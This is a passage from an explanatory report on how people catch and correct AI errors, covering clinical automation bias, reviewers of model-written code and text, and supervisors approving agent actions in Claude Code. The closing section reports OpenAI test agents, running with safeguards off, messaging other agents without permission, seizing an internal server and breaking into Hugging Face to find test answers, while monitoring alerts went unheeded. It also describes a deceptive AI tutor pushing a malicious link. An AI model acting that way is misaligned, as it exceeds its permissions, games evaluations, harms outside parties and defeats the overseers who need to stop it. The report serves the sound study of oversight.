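Wrong marks had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the normal mammograms that the AI marked when they read them unaided, and 39% when they could see the marks. This may be because the system showed a score with each mark, and a low score reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, which had scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly suspected cancer without the AI, but only two did with it.

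All the readings with AI came second, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the marks from a general reluctance to report cancer in the second round. Such reluctance would also explain both results, since it would raise misses and reduce false alarms.

The eye-tracking data suggest that readers searched less when the AI had missed a cancer, pausing to look at a point 0.44 times a second, down from 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) attributes the undetected cancers to this reduced search effort. But a 6% drop in the rate of pauses seems small next to a doubling of the miss rate. Knowing whether each reader's gaze landed on the cancer would help distinguish readers who never checked that spot from those who looked at it but either did not recognise the cancer or took the absence of an AI mark as reassurance.

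An overall count of pauses also doesn't show where people look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support detected breast cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI marks the right places, but a cancer it leaves unmarked is more likely to be in the part that gets less attention.

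### Why experience helps with some errors

Experience seems to protect clinicians better when AI marks something wrongly than when it misses something. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI had wrongly marked some normal blood vessels as aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%.

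An expert can inspect a wrongly marked vessel and recognise a harmless variation, but has no marked spot to inspect when the AI misses something. That would explain why very experienced readers resisted the false aneurysm marks while Taib's experienced readers missed so many cancers, although the scans, AI systems and tasks also differed.

Specific training may matter as much as years of work. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared radiology residents early in their training with advanced residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation. On malignant cases, misleading AI output nearly halved the early residents' diagnostic accuracy, while the advanced residents maintained theirs.

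In that comparison, when the AI was right, early residents chose the correct management for 92% of malignant cases but the correct BI-RADS category for only 44%. Many of them apparently chose the right management without being able to classify the image, perhaps because they followed the AI. A hospital that reviewed only their management decisions would see few errors until the AI was wrong.

### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

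Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons, so a clinician has to judge the argument as well as the answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

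About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

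These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the adjusted difference for the other three was about 37 points. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so it matters little that ChatGPT-4o is now an old model.

As in the 2023 mammography experiment, the comparison group received correct advice, so the gap partly reflects the loss of that help. The gap also doesn't show whether physicians accepted a wrong diagnosis without thinking or had doubts and gave in. They were free to ignore ChatGPT and use conventional resources instead, so the result can't be explained by a lack of any means of checking.

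### Giving up a correct first judgement

Recording clinicians' opinions before they see automated advice helps to show when they defer to it. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* analysed 1,300 assessments of ear images, each with a diagnosis before and after the AI's recommendation. The first diagnosis differed from the recommendation in 499 assessments. Clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these (79%), and 379 of the 395 switches (96%) led to the right diagnosis.

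Supervision depends on the disagreements in which the clinician was right and the AI was wrong. The published figures do not give their number directly, but they do limit it:

- In 13 disagreements, clinicians abandoned a correct first diagnosis.
- In 33, they rejected the AI's recommendation and ended with the right diagnosis. At most 14 of these involved a change to some other diagnosis, so clinicians kept a correct first diagnosis between 19 and 33 times.
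- They had therefore started out right in between 32 and 46 disagreements.

Clinicians who were right when the AI disagreed with them thus gave up the correct answer between 28% and 41% of the time. They had already recorded the right diagnosis and could see that the AI's differed, which is a strong cue that one of the two was wrong. Still, some first diagnoses may have been little more than guesses, and a clinician who drops a lucky guess has not really detected the AI's error. The small number of cases also makes the percentage uncertain.

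Clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, but in 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis. Counting all 46 would greatly overstate how often clinicians deferred to an AI error.

A clinician can also agree with wrong advice because they would have made the same mistake without it. *AISIM* allowed for this by comparing the diagnoses of doctors with and without an AI tool. When the tool's top three suggestions were all wrong, doctors who saw them had about 3.8 times the odds of giving the AI's diagnosis. If 10% of doctors would have given that diagnosis without the tool, this would raise the share to about 30%. The odds ratio is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 8.8.

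Some evidence points the other way. In breast screening, two readers often assess each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers' decisions after a first opinion from an AI with their decisions after one from a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Second readers seem to have been more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague. But final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI wrongly flagged more normal mammograms.

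*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* found that when most of the radiologists in a group contradicted the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 instances (88%). In 52 of the 76, the AI had missed a fracture. This shows that radiologists can correct an AI, even when its error is failing to flag something. The 88% doesn't measure how often they detect AI errors, because the 86 instances exclude every error that most of the radiologists accepted.

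### Dismissing valid advice

Clinicians have long had the opposite problem with drug alerts, which they often override. HospiMedica's *Doctors Issuing Electronic Prescriptions Override Most Safety Alerts* (2009) describes research by two Boston hospitals in which clinicians preferred their own judgement to the computer's warnings. A high override rate does not by itself show whether the overrides were right. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 alerts are valid and doctors override 900. They may have made no mistakes, heeding exactly the 100 valid alerts, or they may have overridden all the valid alerts and heeded 100 invalid ones.

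The prescribing experiment tested valid alerts on their own, and students overrode 8.3% of them. The alerts concerned errors that an independent pharmacist had rated as significant, serious or potentially lethal. Students often justified an override by explaining why the patient needed the medicine, with reasons such as "vomiting" or "patient usual dose", which did not address the warning. When students rejected a false alert, many cited the drug reference, which listed no such problem. A reason that addresses the warning is better evidence of supervision than the override alone, though some students gave the patient's usual medicine as their reason for overriding false alerts too.

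Clinicians also reject good advice from newer systems. In the study of ear images, they reached a correct diagnosis in only 33 of the 104 cases where they rejected the advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* had examiners assess Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, before and after seeing AI suggestions. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct decision to a wrong one after a correct suggestion. So experience does not always make people better at using advice, even if it helps them resist wrong marks.

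Past false alarms give clinicians a reason to dismiss alerts. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used AI to look for bleeding in the skull. Only 12 agreed that false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 22 thought the time spent on false alerts outweighed the tool's benefits.

About half of the radiologists said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only 2 of the 65 said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. A radiologist who consistently dismissed conflicting advice would gain almost nothing from the tool, because it can only correct a reader who is willing to reconsider. They would also be safe from its errors if they formed their own impression first. These survey answers are very different from the 79% acceptance rate for ear images, but the ear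 clinicians had a tool that was usually right when it disagreed with them, and what radiologists say in a survey may differ from what they do.

### Attempts to reduce the errors

Telling clinicians to check the advice is the simplest measure, and it seems to achieve little. Every student in the prescribing experiment received that instruction, yet when the alerts were wrong, they opened the relevant page for only 15% of the unsafe medicines. Lyell and colleagues also report little success from earlier attempts to train people about automation bias, prompt them to verify or expose them to automation failures. They are less hopeful about planted failures than some laboratory results suggest.

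The trial in Pakistan is weak evidence against training in AI literacy. A 20-hour course did not prevent a large drop in accuracy, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether the drop would have been larger without it.

A case-by-case warning has better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour, averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

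The coloured light works much like an alarm, giving the physician a cue where there was none. The trial tested it together with the benchmark figure, so the separate effect of each is unknown. It is harder to know whether the light would work on errors that a language model makes by itself. Other models may detect an error that a researcher has planted, but if they make the same mistake as the original model, the light will be green despite the error.

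The wording of a general warning can matter too. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, with help from an AI. In the first phase, when the AI's advice was wrong, participants given no information about its accuracy erred 29% of the time. Those told that it was 80% correct erred 20% of the time, and those told that it was 20% wrong, an equivalent statement, erred 13% of the time.

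The warning did not appear to make people worse at using correct advice. That suggests it did more than make them object to everything, a risk Laux and Ruschemeier raised about warnings under the AI Act. But most of the other images were easy enough that people made almost no errors on them, so any harm would have been hard to detect. Diagnosis is harder, and the result may not carry over to clinicians.

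Extra explanation can make people's judgments worse. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreting X-ray images generally became less accurate after they saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the areas that influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose again when they saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. A heatmap may draw people away from a correct first impression without showing them what the AI concluded.

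Clinicians who commit to a judgement before seeing the advice should be less likely to accept it unchecked, since they have to examine the case first. The studies of ear images and Barrett's oesophagus both collected a first judgement, but used it to measure changes of mind. To measure the benefit of judging first, researchers would have to compare these clinicians with others who saw the advice at once. The ear results suggest that the benefit is limited, because clinicians who had recorded the right diagnosis still gave it up in at least a quarter of the cases where the AI disagreed.

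Designers can also change which errors the clinician has to catch. Taib and colleagues recommend calibrating the score at which the AI marks an area, because readers in their experiment handled false marks much better than cancers the AI had missed. With a lower threshold, the AI would mark some of the cancers it now misses. It would also slow the work, since median reading time in the experiment was 25 seconds for images with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. If most of the additional marks were false, radiologists might start to dismiss them, as doctors dismiss drug alerts.

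## Reviewers of text and code written by language models

People who review a language model's writing often have to write the correction themselves, whereas a doctor can reject a suggested diagnosis with a click. Suppose a model summarises a lease and gives the notice period as 30 days instead of 60. The wrong sentence reads as smoothly as the rest and nothing flags it, so the reviewer can find the error only by comparing the summary with the lease, but can then fix it in a second. If the summary instead omits a clause that lets the landlord end the lease early, the reviewer has to notice that the clause is missing, then understand it well enough to summarise it.

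Unlike prose, code can be run, and some faults become obvious because they stop the program. *Unreliable in Practice* (2026) analyses 86,726 such errors in code written by seven language models in four programming languages. It leaves out silent failures, in which the program runs normally but gives a wrong answer. These seem to be common, since *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) lists functional bugs, in which the code does not do what it should, as one of the two kinds that researchers report most often.

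People do not always look for errors in a model's output. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites laboratory studies in which participants accepted generated code without validating it. Some programmers check the code only by asking the model to explain it, although the explanation may also be wrong.

### Showing people a model's answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can catch the mistakes of a model that usually does better than they do. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, reading long texts and detecting deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They also collected answers from 420 people recruited online,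 who were not experts but could search the internet. On the main test set, the model was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the people's majority answer.

The researchers then focused on questions where the model was least confident, since a sensible system would pass those to a person. One new group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. Another saw each question split into smaller ones and answered those the model was unsure about. The table gives the share of correct responses on 122 of these questions.

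| | Model's own answer right (46 questions) | Model's own answer wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People who saw two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| People who answered smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was a statistically insignificant 5.3 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to over-reliance.

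The accuracy figures alone are weak evidence for that. Even a careful reviewer would gain more from right suggestions, because a right suggestion gives the answer, while a wrong one can help only by ruling something out. Both gains also have wide margins of error, and a rough calculation from the published ranges puts the difference between them anywhere from about −2 to 26 points. Unlike the clinicians in the mammography and prescribing experiments, these people did no worse with wrong advice than with none, but they already got four in five of those questions wrong without advice, so they had little accuracy to lose.

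Participants adopted one of the suggestions in 77% of responses when the model's own answer was right and in 61% when it was wrong. If we treat rejecting the suggestions as calling the model wrong, participants could barely tell its good answers from its bad ones, with a hit rate of 39% and a false alarm rate of 23%. In the equal-width model of signal detection theory, those rates give a sensitivity of about 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 2.2 for the reviewers in the earlier example.

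### Rejecting a wrong answer without having the right one

Not everyone who adopted a suggestion when the model was wrong ended up with a wrong answer. They were right 22.0% of the time, presumably because one of the two suggestions could be correct even when the model's main answer was not. (On a yes-or-no question, two different suggestions cover every possible answer.) People who rejected the suggestions were right 28.9% of the time. Out of 100 responses to questions that the model got wrong, that gives:

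| | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted a suggestion | 13 | 48 |
| Gave a different answer | 11 | 28 |

People accepted a wrong answer about 48 times in 100. If we count those as misses and everyone else as having noticed the error, the miss rate is 48% and the correction failure rate is slightly over half (28 of 52). The 13 people who picked a correct suggestion may just have been lucky. Without them, the miss rate is 55% (48 of 87) and the correction failure rate is about 71% (28 of 39).

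By either count, people were at least as bad at correcting errors as at noticing them. Correction was much easier in the prescribing experiment, where students only had to remove a medicine, than it was here, where people had to find the right answer to a hard question.

The split is rough, because the experiment recorded people's answers but not whether they doubted the model's. Someone who typed a third answer may have ignored the suggestions and followed their own theory. The questions were also unusually hard, and specialists might have known how to correct the model's answer.

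The full set of questions supports the idea that knowledge was scarce. The model got about 31% of them wrong, and the majority of people were right on fewer than a third of those (8.9% of all questions). This limits what any arrangement for sharing the work could achieve. The best one Xu and colleagues tested, which used the more confident party's answer under certain conditions, scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone.

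The type of question affected what people did with a wrong suggestion. On tedious tasks that a patient person could solve, people seemed to use the suggestion as a shortcut instead of doing the work. On fact-finding questions, a nearly right suggestion sometimes helped because people could quickly check and fix it. People also seemed to settle on the first of the two suggestions and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

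### Business users checking an analysis

Three recent experiments on reviewing code each cover a different part of the job, and none measures both noticing errors and repairing them. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, measured only noticing. Their participants, who worked in marketing and sales and had no professional programming experience, read plain-language accounts of what a model's code had done with a company's sales data and listed any shortcomings they saw.

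The conditions favoured detection, since each of the eight tasks carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, participants had to restate the method in their own words, and the top three performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. Even so, the ten people in the first survey did not consistently detect any of the flaws, and each of them missed some that could have led to a bad business decision.

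In one task, the model had to estimate how much sales would rise if a company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Only five of the ten participants noticed this, though noticing it takes no technical knowledge. In a second survey, where the researchers set out the model's method as separate steps, eight of nine noticed. When each step also came with two alternative methods, four of nine did. These groups are too small to establish that the alternatives made people less likely to notice the mistake, but participants described the alternatives as too technical.

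Participants flagged explicit mistakes more often than omissions. Nobody named the factors the model should have added to its sales forecast. Most also missed that it had ignored holidays when explaining sudden peaks in sales, although seasonal demand is basic knowledge in marketing. The breast-screening readers had similar trouble with cancers the AI had left unmarked. Some participants also flagged correct output as wrong, such as a manager who wanted more of the data used for testing than for training.

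Virk and Liu did not ask anyone to correct the analysis. A marketer who notices the model tried only one price can ask it to try the others, but one who suspects the statistical method is wrong may not know what to ask for.

### Developers looking at code with an AI label

Professional developers should be better placed to review code, and they seem to look harder when they believe a model wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code before current coding tools existed, and the researchers added faults to it. In some files, a label attributed passages to a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a given passage with the label, and others saw it without.

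Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at labelled passages when the code was complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. Twenty of the 32 said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The other 12 had changed their criteria, for example by paying more attention to whether the logic was correct. Fourteen used the prompt in their review, some as a statement of what the code was supposed to do.

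Reviewers who look longer may detect more errors. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research that found a correlation between time spent looking at buggy code and the number of bugs found. But they deliberately did not score whether their own participants found the faults, so their experiment gives neither a miss rate nor a correction failure rate. Some drivers on the test track were looking straight at the obstacle when they hit it, which is a reason not to treat attention as detection.

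### Students repairing faults that a test had announced

The largest of the three experiments measured only repair. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) analysed the work of 917 students on an introductory programming course in Auckland. Students described a task in plain English, GPT-4o-mini wrote the program, and the teaching platform ran it against hidden tests.

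If the program failed, the student saw the failed test, and the researchers call this a natural bug. If the program passed, the same model added a small bug that made it fail, for instance by changing a program that counts negative numbers to add two for each instead of one. The student could then edit the code or send the model a new prompt, without knowing which kind of bug it was. Students knew from the failed test that something was wrong, so the results don't show how many of these bugs they would have noticed unaided.

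The table shows how often a student's first response to the first bug in a session succeeded. Edits count as successful if the student got the program working without sending another prompt. A new prompt counts as successful if the model's next program would have passed without the new bug that the platform planted in it.

| First response | Planted bug | Natural bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code | 92.2% | 63.3% |
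| Sent a new prompt | 87.7% | 43.3% |
| All responses | 89.9% | 51.2% |

The correction failure rate on the first response was about 10% for planted bugs and 49% for natural ones. Students often recovered later, and about 90% of all sessions succeeded.

Students who edited the code typically changed about 4 characters to fix a planted bug, but 24 to fix a natural one. Natural bugs often came from the student's instructions to the model. In one session, a student asked the model to reverse part of a list when the task was to sort it, and a small edit can't turn a program that reverses into one that sorts.

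Some of the gap may come from differences between the students. A planted bug appeared only after a student's prompt had produced a working program, so students who were given one often already understood the task. Task difficulty explains less of the gap, which also appeared within each of the four tasks that had enough planted bugs to compare.

Given this result, experiments with planted faults, which include most of the clinical ones, may underestimate how often people fail to correct the errors they notice in a model's own work. If the planted faults are small slips in otherwise sound work, people who notice them will correct them more easily than they would the errors that a model makes by itself.

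### When a machine does the noticing

The tests on the students' platform detected every failure, but someone had to write those tests for tasks with known answers. Researchers have also trained language models to look for faults in open-ended work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at OpenAI called CriticGPT, a model that reads a question and an answer and comments on specific passages of the answer.

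The researchers needed code with known bugs, so they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the ratings to train CriticGPT.

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code without help. They could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they lacked specialist knowledge or the bugs were hard to find. They add that some people could surely outperform the models.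 Raters preferred the model's critique to a person's in 63% of cases when the errors were ChatGPT's own rather than inserted.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. The researchers could adjust how many by generating 28 critiques or partial critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of:

predicted quality rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which list more real faults and more invented ones. In signal detection terms, changing the bonus is much like moving the cut-off.

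When contractors received CriticGPT's comments as a first draft, the contractor and critic together caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Contractors often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often added their own. They mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments and searched less for bugs it had missed, which helps with false alarms but may let those missed bugs through. Nobody in this experiment had to repair the code, so it does not show how many of the caught bugs the contractors could have fixed.

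Newer models can reliably catch one kind of bug and still miss another. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which models reviewed Python functions with one planted bug each. Claude, Anthropic's model, found all five textbook bugs in every run, including an error in the leap-year rule for century years. Detection rates for bugs that only someone who knew the code's field would notice ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. In all five reviews of a function that estimates interest or other rates between known values, the AI reviewer objected to an assumption about sorting, missed that the estimation method was wrong, and declared the code correct.

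Each experiment used only five functions, so these figures cannot give a general miss rate. But the last case shows how a machine reviewer could make a fault harder for a person to notice. A developer could take an AI reviewer's approval as confirmation that the code is sound, much as the board operator at Texas City took a silent alarm to mean that nothing was wrong.

### A model's confidence as a warning

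A simpler way to direct reviewers' attention is to have them check only the answers in which the model has low confidence. Xu and colleagues measured how well this works using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The best method reached about 0.8 on the low-confidence questions from all the tests together. Every method they tried scored about 0.5 on the questions about deceptive behaviour, so a reviewer relying on the model's confidence there would have checked an essentially random selection.

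Their attempt to split questions into smaller ones failed on the same material for a different reason. One transcript showed an AI tutor that was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the problem into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and deterring cats. None of them asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the participants never got the chance to notice it. (Supervisors who approve an agent's actions also depend on what the system puts in front of them.)

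### Two rates of 80% in US food assistance

A simulation of food-assistance payments shows how a machine's miss rate and a person's correction failure rate combine. From October 2027, American states whose payment errors reach 6% of the benefits they issue under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) will have to pay part of the cost of those benefits. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated what would happen if a language model read each case file before payment and flagged possible errors for a member of staff to check.

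The simulation uses real records of past payment errors but assumes how well the AI and its reviewers perform. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors that the file could reveal, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. Chohlas-Wood describes these figures as plausible and says that performance may differ in practice.

If reviewers check only what the AI flags, they correct 64% of the detectable errors (0.8 × 0.8). Of every 100 such errors, the AI misses 20, and reviewers fail to correct 16 of the 80 that it flags. Each rate also had a lower and a higher setting. The last two columns show how many of the 27 states and districts that began at or above the 6% limit would fall below it.

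| AI flags | Reviewers correct | Corrected through flags | Below 6% with flags alone | Below 6% with flags and other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 19 | 26 |
| 60% | 80% | 48% | 17 | 25 |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 21 | 27 |
| 80% | 60% | 48% | 17 | 24 |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 21 | 27 |

When staff review only flagged cases, it makes no difference which rate changes, because the two rates are multiplied together. It does make a difference when staff check all the flags and then search the unflagged cases. They can still find an error that the AI missed, but they never return to a flagged case to find one that a reviewer failed to correct.

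If each case contains one error and staff have time to search every unflagged case, the simulation's main assumptions lead to 74 corrections per 100 errors. Reviewers correct 64 errors after a flag, and ordinary searches, which are assumed to succeed half the time, correct 10 of the 20 unflagged errors. If the AI's detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, the total falls to 68 (48 + 20). If the reviewers' correction rate falls from 80% to 60% instead, the total falls to 58 (48 + 10). The second drop is more than twice as large only because staff search the cases the AI misses, while flagged errors that reviewers fail to correct don't get a second check.

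Flags save money because they show staff where to look. The simulation assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes and that four in five flags are real. For 100 detectable errors, staff would spend about eight hours checking 100 flags and would correct 64 errors, or one every eight minutes. An ordinary search takes ten minutes for each part of a case. If one part in ten contained an error, staff would spend 200 minutes searching for each error they corrected. Risk scores can narrow the gap by sending staff to the cases most likely to contain errors, but the median cost of reaching the 6% limit was still about seven times as high with risk scores alone as with scores and flags together.

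Errors that leave no trace in the file matter more than either of the 80% figures. No check of the documents will reveal income from a job the applicant never mentioned. The number of places that got below the limit with flags alone ranged from 14 to 27, depending on how broad a list of errors the AI could detect in the simulation. False flags only wasted time in this simulation, but real reviewers might also "correct" a payment that was right, as the medical students did when they withheld safe medicines after false alerts.

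### Models that find errors and models that fix them

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) studied detection and correction separately in language models. They wanted to know why models of that time often made their answers worse when they tried to correct their own reasoning. They collected logical mistakes made by language models and tested whether several leading models could find them. The models generally struggled, even when the mistake was unambiguous.

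The researchers then tested correction separately by giving the model the true location of the mistake and having it go back to that point. This improved its results on all five reasoning tasks. Tyen and colleagues concluded that the models corrected themselves poorly because they had trouble finding their mistakes rather than fixing them. Pointing out every mistake keeps the result from being skewed toward mistakes that are easy to notice, and it prevents false alarms from sending the model back to repair a correct step.

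More recent evidence is mixed and covers only finding errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still had trouble locating mistakes in wrong solutions to maths problems, even when given a correct solution. The code reviews from 2026 found textbook bugs every time but were unreliable on bugs that required specialist knowledge. These results don't establish how well the strongest models of 2026 locate errors in reasoning, or whether they still fix errors more reliably than they find them.

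These findings about models don't show which step people fail at more often, since a model may miss an error for reasons unrelated to human attention or trust. They do bear on how a person and a model might share the work. If a model can fix an error once someone has pointed to it, the reviewer no longer has to write the correction. But the fix is also model output, and it comes with no warning of any new mistakes. When the Auckland students asked GPT-4o-mini to try again after a natural bug, its next program was still wrong more than half the time, and they knew that only because the platform tested it.

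## Supervisors of AI agents that act on their own

The Auckland students could try again after a faulty program because nobody was using it yet. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task itself, running commands, editing files or using websites over many steps. By the time its supervisor notices a mistake, the agent may already have deleted a database or sent a message, and it may still be working. To correct the mistake, the supervisor has to stop the agent in time and repair what it has done.

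### How often people approve, reject and interrupt

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97% figure is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't establish it. As with overridden drug alerts, we can't interpret the rate without knowing which requests should have been rejected. The 39% figure is also hard to interpret, since users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

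The approval rate also covers only actions the agent asks about. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. In those sessions, the user can catch a mistake only by watching the agent and interrupting it.

A study Anthropic released in February 2026 looked at how supervision changes with experience. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that this share passes 40% by a user's 750th session, and that interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

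Experienced users may interrupt more because they are better at spotting mistakes. They may also need to interrupt more because they gave up the chance to reject each action beforehand. Or they may interrupt just to add an instruction. A user who interrupts 9% of turns could still miss most of the agent's errors.

### One dangerous command in a session

To measure misses, researchers have to know which actions are wrong. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

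Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The remaining 86.4% may include testers who noticed the danger but approved the command anyway, perhaps because the code wasn't theirs. By the formula for combining the two failure rates, if both steps failed equally often, each would have to fail 63% of the time to give a total of 86.4%. Correction would therefore be the weaker step only if more than 63% of the testers who noticed the danger approved the command. That seems unlikely, because rejecting a request is about the easiest form of correction.

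Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 3% of them, as ordinary users did, their sensitivity would have been about 0.8 standard deviations, which is only slightly better than chance. The reviewers in the earlier signal detection example had a sensitivity of 2.2.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which an automated check blocks risky actions and allows the rest. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). The testers had rejected only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, so requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

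Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, and testers with nothing at stake may have paid less attention than people working on their own projects. But its data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison also has weaknesses, because a model graded the harm and the two groups of sessions may have involved different users and tasks.

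In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In Claude Code, the person starts approving commands again after auto mode's check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so people take over in the sessions where the check has blocked the most actions. They may be fresher than someone who has answered 50 requests, but they may also have followed less of what the agent was doing.

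### The attack on Hugging Face

People who supervise agents inside an AI company have monitoring tools and security teams, but also far more agents to watch. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack.

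OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these events and times.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and take it offline |
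| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11 July, 4:38 a.m. | Agents first obtain internal information from Hugging Face |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 19 July, 12:03 p.m. | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises another alert |
| 19 July, 5:37 p.m. | Staff begin to stop the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |

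OpenAI's alert came 8 days and 7 hours after the agents first obtained Hugging Face's information. The alert was about activity inside OpenAI's own network, and nobody connected it with Hugging Face until the next day.

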